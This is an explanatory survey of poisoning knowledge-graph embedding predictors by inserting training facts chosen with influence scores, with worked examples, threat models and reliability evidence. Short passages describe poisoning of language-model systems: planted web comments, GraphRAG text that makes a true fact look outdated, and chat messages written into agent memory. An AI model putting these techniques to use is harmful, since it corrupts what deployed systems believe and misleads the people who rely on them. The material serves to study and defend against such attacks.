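# Poisoning knowledge-graph and other relational predictors by inserting training facts chosen with influence functions

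## What does a knowledge-graph predictor learn, and what can an attacker change by adding facts?

A knowledge graph is a database of short statements, called facts or triples. Each has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Karl, lives_in, Country_K). The subjects and objects are called entities and can be people, bank accounts, countries, drugs or films. Search engines, online shops and social networks rely on knowledge graphs, and *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) lists fraud detection and biomedical research among their other uses.

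Large knowledge graphs tend to be incomplete. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 66% of the entries for people lacked a birthplace in Freebase, a public encyclopedic graph that volunteers helped to compile, and in the similar DBpedia. Link prediction tries to fill in missing facts. A program learns from the stored facts, scores candidate facts and proposes the highest-scoring ones. Because it learns from whatever the graph contains, anyone who can add facts before training can change its predictions, which is called data poisoning. One line of work, with its core experiments in 2019 to 2021, chooses the facts to insert using influence scores, which estimate how much each training fact affects a given prediction.

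The attack literature likes to explain the danger with a bank. In Bhardwaj's version, Karl deposits money in an account that Joe owns, and the graph also ties Joe to illegal drugs and poaching. Nobody has recorded (Karl, works_with, Joe), but a good predictor ranks it high, and an investigator would want to look into it. Karl would rather that didn't happen. He gets two more facts into the graph, (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Acc_clean, owned_by, Alice). The bank retrains its predictor, and Joe slips down the list of Karl's likely associates. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, draw the same scheme with a mobster and an innocent man called Bob. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, make do with a single added fact.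 In none of these additions does the attacker touch a true record. (The literature treats inserted facts as false, though Karl could make the first of his true simply by paying some money into Alice's account.)

### Scoring a fact

The predictors under attack are embedding models, which learn a vector (a list of numbers) for every entity and every relation. They compute a fact's score from the vectors of its two entities and its relation. Four models appear repeatedly in the attack experiments, and they differ mainly in how they compute this score.

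DistMult is the simplest to do by hand. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiply the three vectors position by position and add up the results:

$$f(s,r,o)=\sum_i s_i\,r_i\,o_i$$

If Karl has the invented two-dimensional vector (1, 2), works_with has (1, 0.5) and Joe has (2, 1), the score of (Karl, works_with, Joe) is 1·1·2 + 2·0.5·1 = 3. Real models use more dimensions (200 in most of the 2021 attribution experiments), but the arithmetic is the same.

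The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so DistMult also gives (Joe, works_with, Karl) a 3. That is fine for works_with but wrong for owns, since Karl's account doesn't own him. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon et al., 2016) addresses this with ComplEx, which uses complex numbers and flips the sign of the imaginary part of the object's vector before multiplying. The score is the real part of the total. With a single complex dimension, if Karl is 1+2i, the account is 2+i, and owns is 1−i, then (Karl, owns, account) scores the real part of (1−i)(1+2i)(2−i), which is 7. Swapping subject and object lowers the score to 1.

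ConvE, the model that Dettmers and colleagues introduced, puts a small neural network in front of the final multiplication. It reshapes the subject and relation vectors into little grids, stacks them, slides filters over the stack as an image classifier would, flattens the output and projects it back to the length of an entity vector. The score is the dot product of that vector with the object's. (Dettmers and colleagues used rectified linear units between the layers; the attack papers print a sigmoid there, which only matters to somebody rebuilding the model from their formula.)

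TransE is the odd one out. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, treat a relation as a shift in space: start at the subject, add the relation, and you should land near the object. The score is the distance by which you miss, with a minus sign:

$$f(s,r,o)=-\lVert s+r-o\rVert$$

With the same vectors as before, Karl plus works_with is (2, 2.5) and Joe is (2, 1). The distance between them is 1.5, so the score is −1.5. A fact that fit perfectly would score 0. The −1.5 is not comparable with DistMult's 3, and in practice each model would learn its own vectors. TransE also fits facts poorly when one subject has many correct objects for the same relation, because Karl plus works_with is only one point.

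DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE are multiplicative models, and TransE is additive. The difference matters for poisoning because some attacks work on only one family, and others need a separate formula for each. It also affects accuracy somewhat. Yang and colleagues compared DistMult and TransE, which have the same number of parameters, on an extract of Freebase. DistMult put the right answer in its top ten 57.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for TransE.

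### Training, and where an inserted fact enters

A graph holds only facts that somebody believed, which leaves the model without examples of falsehood. So the training procedure makes some up. It takes a stored fact, say (Karl, works_with, Dana), and swaps the subject or the object for another entity. The results are synthetic negatives, and training pushes stored facts above them. Yang and colleagues used a margin loss for this:

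$$\max\{0,\;1+f(\text{negative})-f(\text{stored fact})\}$$

If Dana scores 4 and a substitute scores 3.5, the loss is 0.5 and training pulls the two apart. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair exerts no further pull. (Bhardwaj's thesis prints the difference the other way round, which would teach a model to prefer the falsehoods.)

The 2021 attribution experiments used a different loss that compares the stored answer with all the entities at once. It turns the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the stored answer:

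$$-\log\frac{e^{f(s,r,o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{f(s,r,o')}}$$

Either way, the procedure treats any answer missing from the graph as wrong. The graph doesn't list Joe as an answer to "whom does Karl work with?", so when training on Dana's fact uses Joe as a substitute, it lowers Joe's score. If Karl does work with Joe, that unrecorded fact can score high only if other facts in the graph about Karl and Joe raise its score enough to offset this.

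An attacker can influence the predictor by inserting a fact, which adds a term to the training loss. If the attacker inserts (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean), training raises that fact's score by shifting the vectors of Karl, deposits and Acc_clean. Karl's vector is also used to score (Karl, works_with, Joe), so that score changes too, although the attacker never mentioned that fact.

*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang et al., 2019) explains that an attacker goes through the entities instead of the relation because a relation takes part in far more facts than an entity does. One added fact is therefore a much larger share of the evidence on an entity such as Karl than of the evidence on a relation such as works_with.

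### From scores to ranks

Scores mean little by themselves, so researchers measure ranks. They replace the object of a test fact with each entity in the graph, sort the results by score, and record the rank of the correct entity. Then they do the same for the subject.

The table continues the DistMult example for the query (Karl, works_with, ?). Dana has the vector (2, 2), Alice (0.5, 2) and Country_K (−1, 1). Suppose that poisoning moves Karl from (1, 2) to (0.5, 2) and leaves every other vector unchanged. This is a simplification, since real training would change other vectors too.

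| Candidate | Score before | Score after | Filtered rank before | Filtered rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (already in the graph) | 4 | 3 | removed | removed |
| Joe (target) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Alice | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Country_K | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

Dana is excluded from the ranking because (Karl, works_with, Dana) is a known fact, and it would be unfair to count a correct answer as a rival that beat Joe. Bordes and colleagues introduced this filtering. Alice overtakes Joe even though her own score falls, because Joe's falls further.

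Two figures summarize the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by the rank, and Hits@1 is the share of test facts ranked first. Suppose an attacker has three targets, all ranked first before the attack and at ranks 1, 2 and 4 after it. MRR falls from 1.00 to (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, about 0.58, and Hits@1 falls from 1.00 to 0.33. MRR is much more sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Falling from first place to second lowers a target's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from fiftieth to hundredth lowers it by only 0.01. The attribution experiments used targets that the clean model ranked first, so both figures start at 1.00 in every attack. Measuring how much of the subsequent drop the inserted fact caused requires controls.

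Filtering also affects which facts an attacker may add. If the attacker inserted (Karl, works_with, Alice) to make the predictor rank Joe below Alice, the filter would treat Alice as a known answer and remove her from the list, leaving Joe with one fewer rival. In the relation-pattern paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the attacker therefore may not insert a decoy fact (a false rival answer) and may add only facts that make the decoy look likely.

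### The two benchmarks

Nearly all the numerical results in this literature come from two public datasets. WN18RR is drawn from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and its entities are word meanings linked by relations such as has_part. FB15k-237 is drawn from Freebase and covers subjects such as people, films and sports teams.

Both datasets replaced earlier versions in which the training data often contained the inverse of a test fact, such as (o, hypernym, s) for (s, hyponym, o). Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple rule exploiting these inverses matched the best models of the day, so they built WN18RR to remove them from the WordNet extract. Toutanova and Chen had already done the same for Freebase.

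After the filtering in Bhardwaj and colleagues' attribution paper, WN18RR has 86,835 training facts, 40,559 entities and 11 relations. FB15k-237 has 272,115 training facts, 14,505 entities and 237 relations. Counting each fact once for its subject and once for its object, an average entity appears in about 4 training facts in WN18RR and about 38 in FB15k-237. A single inserted fact is therefore a much larger share of the training data about an average entity in WN18RR, and should have more effect there.

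The same paper gives the accuracy of the four models before any attack:

| Model | Family | WN18RR: MRR / Hits@1 | FB15k-237: MRR / Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | multiplicative | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.34 / 0.24 |
| ComplEx | multiplicative | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.34 / 0.25 |
| ConvE | multiplicative | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.32 / 0.23 |
| TransE | additive | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.33 / 0.24 |

On Freebase, these predictors rank the right answer first only about a quarter of the time, so an attack that lowers a correct first-place answer targets the minority of cases where the model did well. On WN18RR, TransE ranked just 15 test facts first, so all of its attack results there are based on those 15 targets, compared with 100 for each of the other combinations of model and dataset.

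### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers, and results mean little without it. Karl wants to lower the rank of one particular fact that the clean model ranks high. He doesn't want to break the whole predictor, because a bank would notice if its fraud detector stopped working. His attack is therefore targeted, whereas an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy overall. Zhang and colleagues also allow for promoting a chosen false fact, but they concentrate on lowering ranks, as does most work on influence-guided insertion.

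The two 2021 papers assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's design and has its learned vectors. A money launderer is unlikely to have a copy of a bank's learned vectors. Bhardwaj defends the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in computer security that a system's safety shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret, and regards the white-box setting as a test of the worst case. That is a fair reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't make the results a good forecast of what an outsider would manage.

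The attacker can't change the vectors directly, only the training facts in the target's neighbourhood, which are those that share an entity with it. Bhardwaj justifies this restriction by saying that training updates a fact's vectors only through its neighbours. This is roughly right, but the relation's vector responds to every fact with that relation, and a loss that compares an answer with all entities slightly changes all of their vectors. The attacker also can't create entities, so Alice and Acc_clean must already be in the bank's graph. Even so, for each of the target's two entities, FB15k-237 offers 14,505 × 237 possible additions, about 3.4 million, compared with at most some thousands of existing facts to delete.

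Attackers are allowed very few changes. The attribution paper gives the attacker one edit per target. The relation-pattern paper allows one decoy for each of the target's two entities, which takes at most four inserted facts because its most elaborate pattern needs two per decoy. Other work treats the limit as a number to vary. In *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), the attacker adds a capped number of facts to the graph while it is under construction. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) also requires each new fact to be plausible, meaning that its relation must already link entities of the same two categories somewhere in the graph. For example, (DDoS, launch-by, brickerbot) is allowed because that relation often links attacks to malware. The attribution paper's threat model has no such condition, so an inserted fact may be obviously absurd to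 a human reader, if the defender has anyone review it.

The attacker must add these facts before training. With images, an attacker can instead alter the pictures a model receives after it is deployed, which security researchers call evasion. That doesn't work on the embedding models here, because they compute a fact's score from three stored vectors without consulting the graph again. If Karl inserts his facts the day after training, his ranking won't change until the bank retrains the model.

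### Why insertion is the realistic power

Researchers often study insertion and deletion together, but an outsider can usually add facts to a knowledge graph far more easily than remove them. Bhardwaj points out that knowledge graphs are often extracted from web text by software or compiled from user submissions, which makes it easy to slip in false data. Anyone who publishes a page or fills in a form can supply text that becomes a new fact. Removing a fact requires write access to the graph or the power to take down every page that supports it. A graph edited by volunteers may let them delete facts as well as add them. In Karl's bank, the asymmetry is nearly absolute, because he can make as many deposits as he likes but can't erase the record of any.

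This argument is based on how graphs are built, not on a recorded attack. The newer evidence comes from demonstrations that cover different parts of the process by which an outsider's input becomes a stored fact.

To add facts to a knowledge graph built from scraped web pages, an attacker must first get text into the scrape. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether comments that outsiders leave on web pages survive the software that turns pages into plain text. To avoid harming live sites, the experiment simulated the attack by replacing existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% of the pairs survived. The paper studied training text for language models, not knowledge graphs. Building a graph from scraped pages starts with a similar extraction step, but the later processing may be stricter.

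GraphRAG is a technique in which a language model answers questions using a graph that software has extracted from documents. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) describes an attack that adds text to put a competing relation into such a graph without removing the original. In its example, the original text says that the Stuxnet malware uses DLL injection, and the planted text says it uses process hollowing. Adding the competing statement wasn't enough, because the system could retrieve both and notice the contradiction. The planted text therefore said that Stuxnet had switched techniques after a certain date, which left the old fact in place but made it seem out of date. The attack targets a language model that reads the graph, not an embedding model that trains on it.

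AI agents that keep a shared memory as a graph and write to it from ordinary conversation give attackers a shorter route. *ShadowMerge* (2026) studies attackers who can only send a chat message. One of its baselines is a single plain statement of the desired falsehood, included to test whether that is enough once the system has extracted a relation from the message, matched the names to existing entities, put the relation into its standard form and, later, retrieved the result. In the 2021 experiments on embedding models, the experimenters bypassed all these stages by writing the false fact directly into the training file, in the graph's own vocabulary, and training a new model on it.

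## How can a training fact's influence on a prediction be estimated without retraining?

The most direct way to measure a training fact's influence on a prediction is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the fact, training the model again and comparing the two predictions. This is too slow to repeat for every fact. In *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback* (Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert, 2020), training one model on FB15k-237 took about 15 minutes, so retraining once for each of the 270,000 or so training facts would take 7.7 years. The paper's own estimate is "over 2 months", which roughly fits if you try only the 5,500 facts that, on average, share an entity or a relation with the prediction. Testing insertions would take even longer. At 15 minutes each, the 3.4 million candidate facts for just one of the target's entities would take nearly a century.

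An influence score replaces retraining with a calculation on a single trained model. The calculation uses the model's learned vectors and usually its gradients, so these attacks assume white-box access.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied an old technique from robust statistics to machine learning. They estimate the effect of slightly changing a fact's weight in the training loss instead of deleting the fact outright.

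Training chooses the parameters $\hat\theta$ (in a knowledge-graph model, all the vectors) that minimise the average loss over $n$ facts:

$$R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(x_i,\theta)$$

Now give one fact $x$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The objective becomes $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(x,\theta)$, and its minimum moves to a new point $\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(x,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

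Write $\Delta$ for the move $\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$. If $\epsilon$ is small then so is $\Delta$, and a first-order expansion around $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\Delta+\epsilon\,g(x)\approx 0$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the fact's loss at $\hat\theta$, and $H$ is the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The expansion leaves out a term that multiplies $\epsilon$ by $\Delta$, since both are small. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimised $R$. That leaves

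$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}g(x)$$

Deleting $x$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so it moves the parameters by $\frac1n H^{-1}g(x)$. Multiplying this by the gradient of the target's loss shows how much the target's loss changes. (The target fact $z$ isn't in the training data, but nothing stops the attacker from computing its loss as if it were.) In their attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues drop the $1/n$, which is the same for every fact, and define the influence score as

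$$\phi_{\mathrm{IF}}(z,x)=g(z)^\top H^{-1}g(x)$$

The gradient $g(x)$ measures how hard the fact pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian measures how little the rest of the data resists that pull, and $g(z)$ measures how sensitive the target's loss is to the resulting change in the parameters. Koh and Liang point out that training examples with a high loss pull harder. With the softmax loss used in the attribution experiments, a fact's pull on its own score is 1 minus the probability the model gives it. A true fact with probability 0.99 has a pull of 0.01, while a false fact with probability 0.01 has a pull of 0.99. This helps an attacker because the model initially gives most false facts a low probability.

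A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$ gives the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 will move the fit by −0.75, to 2.25. The true mean of the other three numbers is 2. For adding a second 6 instead, the formula predicts 3.75, and the true answer is 3.6. With thousands of numbers the difference would be negligible, but an average entity in WN18RR appears in only about four facts.

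### The sign rule

A positive influence score means that deleting $x$ would raise the target's loss, so $x$ supports the target. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) likewise states that removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

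Inserting a fact has the opposite effect to deleting it. Insertion sets $\epsilon=+1/n$, so the target's loss changes by $-\phi_{\mathrm{IF}}/n$. A harmful insertion is therefore a fact whose own score is strongly negative. An attacker who can delete facts would remove the existing ones with the highest scores, but adding a second copy of one of those would help the target.

The sign is easy to reverse by mistake. Koh and Liang's basic formula gives the effect of adding weight to a training example, and they flip its sign for removal. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) and *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) both print the formula for adding weight but describe the result as the effect of removal. An attacker who followed either paper literally would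 insert facts from the wrong end of the list.

Even with the right sign, a higher loss doesn't guarantee a lower rank. The softmax loss compares Joe with every entity, including Dana, whom the graph already lists as Karl's colleague. An insertion that only raises Dana's score raises Joe's loss, but the filtered ranking excludes Dana, so Joe's rank doesn't change.

The sign rule also gives no method for finding a good candidate among millions. Koh and Liang could adjust the pixels of a training image step by step in the direction that most increased the loss on a test image. Their classifier, trained on 1,800 images to separate dogs from fish, got 591 of 600 test images right. Attacking those 591 one at a time, they could reverse the prediction for 335 (57%) by imperceptibly altering one training image, and for all but one by altering ten. An attacker can't adjust a fact gradually in this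 way, because there is no fact halfway between (Karl, deposits, Acc_clean) and (Karl, deposits, Acc_joe). Koh and Liang note that their formula also covers discrete changes, though they didn't test any. They also retrained only the top layer of the network, which amounts to logistic regression, the sort of model on which influence functions work best.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

A DistMult model of FB15k-237 with 200-dimensional vectors has about 2.9 million parameters. Its Hessian has the square of that number of entries, or 8.7 trillion. Using the Hessian directly would require storing about 35 terabytes, at four bytes per entry, and then inverting the matrix.

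The score depends on the Hessian $H$ only through the vector $H^{-1}g(z)$, which has 2.9 million entries. The attacker computes this vector once for each target, then takes its dot product with the gradient of any training fact. The attacker can compute the vector without writing down $H$. The product of $H$ and a vector $v$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and standard software can compute it for one training example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

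Koh and Liang describe two ways of getting from products with $H$ to a product with $H^{-1}$. The conjugate gradient method looks for the vector $t$ that minimises $\frac12 t^\top Ht-v^\top t$, which is $H^{-1}v$, but each step goes through the whole training set. The LiSSA estimator is faster on large datasets because it samples one training example per step. It starts from $s_0=v$ and repeats

$$s_j=v+(I-H_j)\,s_{j-1}$$

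where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the sampled example. With a single parameter, $H_j=0.5$ at every step and $v=1$, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaches 2, which is 1/0.5. With $H_j=3$ it runs 1, −1, 3, −5 and blows up, so users first scale the loss down far enough for the sequence to settle. Since each sample is only a noisy stand-in for the full Hessian, they also average several runs. On a dataset of 55,000 handwritten digits, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 steps, which is fewer samples than there were images.

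The derivation also assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. DistMult breaks this assumption. Doubling the first number in every entity's vector and dividing the first number in every relation's vector by four changes no score. Without regularisation (a penalty on large vectors), the loss is therefore flat in that direction and $H$ has no inverse. Regularisation removes the flat direction, but flipping the sign of the first number in every entity's vector still changes neither the scores nor the penalty, because each score multiplies two entity vectors together and the signs cancel. Different sets of vectors can therefore reach the same minimum loss, whereas a strictly convex loss would have only one minimum.

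The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. Bhardwaj and colleagues tune $\lambda$ to make every eigenvalue positive. Damping also changes the influence estimate. If $\lambda$ is very large, differences in curvature hardly matter, and the influence function is approximately a dot product of gradients divided by $\lambda$.

### Gradient similarity

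That plain dot product is already an influence score in its own right. Gradient similarity compares the gradients of the two facts and skips the Hessian altogether. Bhardwaj and colleagues use three forms of it:

| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Dot product | $g(z)\cdot g(x)$ |
| Distance | $-\lVert g(z)-g(x)\rVert$ |
| Cosine | $\dfrac{g(z)\cdot g(x)}{\lVert g(z)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert}$ |

Two facts with similar gradients move the parameters in similar directions, so training on one should also lower the loss on the other. But this reasoning leaves out how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter, and that can change which fact ranks highest. Suppose the model has two parameters and the target's gradient is $g(z)=(1,2)$. One training fact has $g(x_1)=(2,1)$, another has $g(x_2)=(1,2)$, and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 4.

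| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Preferred fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 | 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 | $x_2$ |
| Gradient distance | −1.41 | 0 | $x_2$ |
| Gradient cosine | 0.8 | 1 | $x_2$ |
| Influence function | 2/1 + 2/4 = 2.5 | 1/1 + 4/4 = 2 | $x_1$ |
| Influence function, damping of 2 | 2/3 + 2/6 = 1 | 1/3 + 4/6 = 1 | tie |

All three forms of gradient similarity rank $x_2$ first, whose gradient is identical to the target's. The influence function ranks $x_1$ first because the loss curves four times as steeply along the second parameter, where $x_2$'s gradient is largest. The two facts tie at $\lambda=2$, and $x_2$ ranks first at any larger value. The choice of $\lambda$, which is made to keep a matrix invertible, can therefore change which fact the attacker selects.

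Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out the Hessian on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful and every other image looked harmful, when in fact many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. This error matters for poisoning because an attacker choosing facts to insert is looking for such harmful examples. The same split need not occur with embedding vectors, though, because it arose from pixel values never being negative, and embedding values can be.

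The sign rule holds for the dot product and the cosine, although the cosine treats small and large opposing gradients as equally harmful. It fails for negated distance, which is never positive. The lowest score goes to the gradient farthest from the target's, which may be at right angles to it and have no first-order effect on the target. An attacker who chose the candidate insertion with the lowest score could therefore easily end up with a harmless fact.

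### Feature similarity

Feature similarity compares the vectors that the model builds for two facts just before adding up their entries into a score, without using gradients. In the DistMult example from the previous section, (Karl, works_with, Joe) scored 2 + 1 = 3, so its feature vector is (2, 1). ComplEx and ConvE provide a vector in the same way, by multiplying position by position and leaving out the final sum. For TransE, Bhardwaj and colleagues use the miss, $-(s+r-o)$, before taking its length.

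The same three forms can be used with feature vectors instead of gradients. The comparison below uses the earlier vectors for works_with and the people, and an invented vector, (−1, 4), for lives_in.

| Training fact | Feature vector | Dot product with target | Distance score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Karl, works_with, Dana) | (2, 2) | 6 | −1 | 0.95 |
| (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) | (1, 8) | 10 | −7.07 | 0.55 |

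The dot product picks the fact about Karl's country only because its vector is long, while distance and cosine pick Dana. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that this bias toward long vectors made the dot product the less effective form of feature similarity in their attacks.

Feature similarity involves no derivative, so it only guesses that similar facts influence each other. It also can't tell whether a fact supports the target or competes with it. For example, (Karl, works_with, Dana) is the closest fact to the target by distance and by cosine, yet training on it lowers Joe's score. In TransE, any fact that the model fits well has a feature vector close to zero, so two well-fitted facts look close together even if one is about bank accounts and the other about poaching. The mathematics gives little reason to expect feature similarity to work, so the case for it has to rest on how well the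 attacks perform.

### Gradient Rollback

The scores so far are calculated from a trained model. Gradient Rollback, which Lawrence and colleagues designed for knowledge-graph models, also uses records kept during training. Whenever a fact causes an update, the method adds the changes in its subject, relation and object vectors to a running total for that fact. To estimate the fact's influence on a target after training, the method subtracts the accumulated changes from the vectors that the fact and target share, recomputes the target's score and takes the difference between the two scores.

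Suppose a training fact shares only Karl with the target fact (Karl, works_with, Joe), and its updates moved Karl's vector by (0.4, −0.2) in total. Rolling back those updates takes Karl from (1, 2) to (0.6, 2.2), and the target's score falls from 3 to 2.3. A second fact's updates moved Karl's vector by (0.5, −2), a much larger change. Rolling back only those updates takes Karl from (1, 2) to (0.5, 4), but the target still scores 3 because the loss in one dimension offsets the gain in the other.

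Anyone who looked only at the size of the updates would choose the second fact, and would choose it again for every other prediction about Karl, since the calculation doesn't involve Joe. Lawrence and colleagues' published formula for Gradient Rollback does take the target into account, because it scores the target again after the rollback. Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless criticize the method for summing a fact's gradients over training without considering the target, and offer this as the likely reason why its deletions did about as well as random ones in their tests. That criticism would be fair for a version that didn't score the target again.

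Lawrence and colleagues' own results may offer a better explanation. They deleted the training fact ranked highest by Gradient Rollback, retrained from scratch and checked whether the model's top answer changed. For comparison, they deleted a random fact that shared an entity or relation with the prediction.

| Dataset and model | Top answer changed after deleting the top-ranked fact | After deleting a random adjacent fact |
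|---|---|---|
| Nations, DistMult | 38% | 18% |
| Nations, ComplEx | 38% | 13% |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 38% | 35% |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 65% | 69% |

On Nations, a graph with only 14 entities, the method clearly works. On FB15k-237 it does no better than chance by this measure, but it looks better on a less strict one. With DistMult, deleting the top-ranked fact lowered the probability of the top answer in 77% of cases, against 59% for a random fact. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the poor result to an unstable model. That seems right, since removing one random neighbour changed the top answer in over a third of cases, even with fixed random seeds.

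They also prove that the method's expected error is smaller than a known limit on how far a prediction can move when one training fact is removed. This is a weak guarantee, because an estimator that always answered "no influence" would have an error equal to the movement itself, and so would also stay within the limit.

Storage is also a practical obstacle for Gradient Rollback, which keeps three vectors for every training fact. For FB15k-237, these vectors take up 55 times as much space as the model, because the graph has far more training facts than entities and relations. Lawrence and colleagues describe the storage as about the size of the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues also argue that the method is likely to work only if the model trains on one fact at a time. Most training takes a single step for a whole batch of facts, so the method would have to work out each fact's share of that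 step.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Influence functions work well when the loss is convex. Koh and Liang found a close match between predicted and actual changes for logistic regression on digits. They also tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had a non-convex loss and was not fully trained. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training images.

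Basu and colleagues tested whether influence estimates agree with retraining for other networks, and found that they mostly don't. For a small network on the Iris flower dataset, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a form of regularisation, but 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network, the correlation was 0.22 on handwritten digits, even with weight decay and with only the 40 most influential training images counted. For one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

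Part of the trouble is that retraining is itself a noisy standard. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues trained a finished model for two more passes without removing anything, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the fragility experiments, and the measures and procedures researchers use to validate these estimates, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

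*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts. Retraining starts from scratch, while the estimate starts from the trained parameters. Damping keeps the estimate close to those parameters. A model that had not finished training also continues to learn during retraining, which has nothing to do with the deleted example. The other two parts are the error of the first-order expansion and the error of solvers such as LiSSA. For most of the networks tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

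So the calculation is fairly accurate, but it answers a different question. Bae and colleagues write that question down as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a model with trained parameters $\theta^s$ and predictions $f$, it is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1n L(x,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

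The first term penalises departures from the trained model's predictions, the second takes away the support of example $x$, and the third keeps the parameters near their current values. Roughly, it asks how the present model would change if it had to forget one example and leave everything else alone. Bae and colleagues deleted random training images from a set of handwritten digits and correlated the influence estimates with three versions of the truth:

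| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

(With only 20 deletions per network, it would be unwise to read much into any single figure.)

Bae and colleagues say the PBRF is good enough for many uses of influence functions, including data poisoning. That is doubtful for the attacks in this literature. Bhardwaj and colleagues train a new model on the poisoned graph and measure the damage to it, which corresponds to the first column of figures. A bank that updated its existing vectors each night, instead of retraining from scratch, would be closer to the second column. But Basu and colleagues found similar correlations when they compared the two kinds of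 retraining, so the size of this problem probably varies a good deal between models.

Inaccurate estimates may matter less to an attacker, who needs one very influential fact and doesn't care whether the other thousands are ranked correctly. Basu and colleagues found that the estimates for a small regularised network were accurate for the 100 most influential training images, but much worse for images at the 30th percentile. Bae and colleagues deleted images at random, most of which probably had little influence to detect.

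It isn't clear which of these networks a knowledge-graph model most resembles. Bhardwaj and colleagues call attribution methods promising because embedding models are shallow, and they train theirs with regularisation, which should also help. But Basu and colleagues found that estimates get worse as networks gain parameters relative to their data, and a 200-dimensional DistMult model has about 11 parameters per training fact on FB15k-237 and 93 on WN18RR. Pezeshkpour and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing influence estimates with retraining on two small knowledge graphs.

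First-order influence estimates the effect of deleting a group of facts by adding up their individual scores. This fails if one fact can make up for the loss of another. If Karl and Joe share both an address and a bank account, deleting either record may do little, while deleting both breaks the link. Basu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang to support the view that group estimates remain accurate for convex losses, even when the changes are fairly large. In the neural network that Bae and colleagues tested, the error of the first-order expansion rose sharply as they removed more of the data. The same happens in the earlier example of four numbers, where deleting both 3 and 6 lowers the mean from 3 to 1.5, but the formula predicts a fall to only 2.25.

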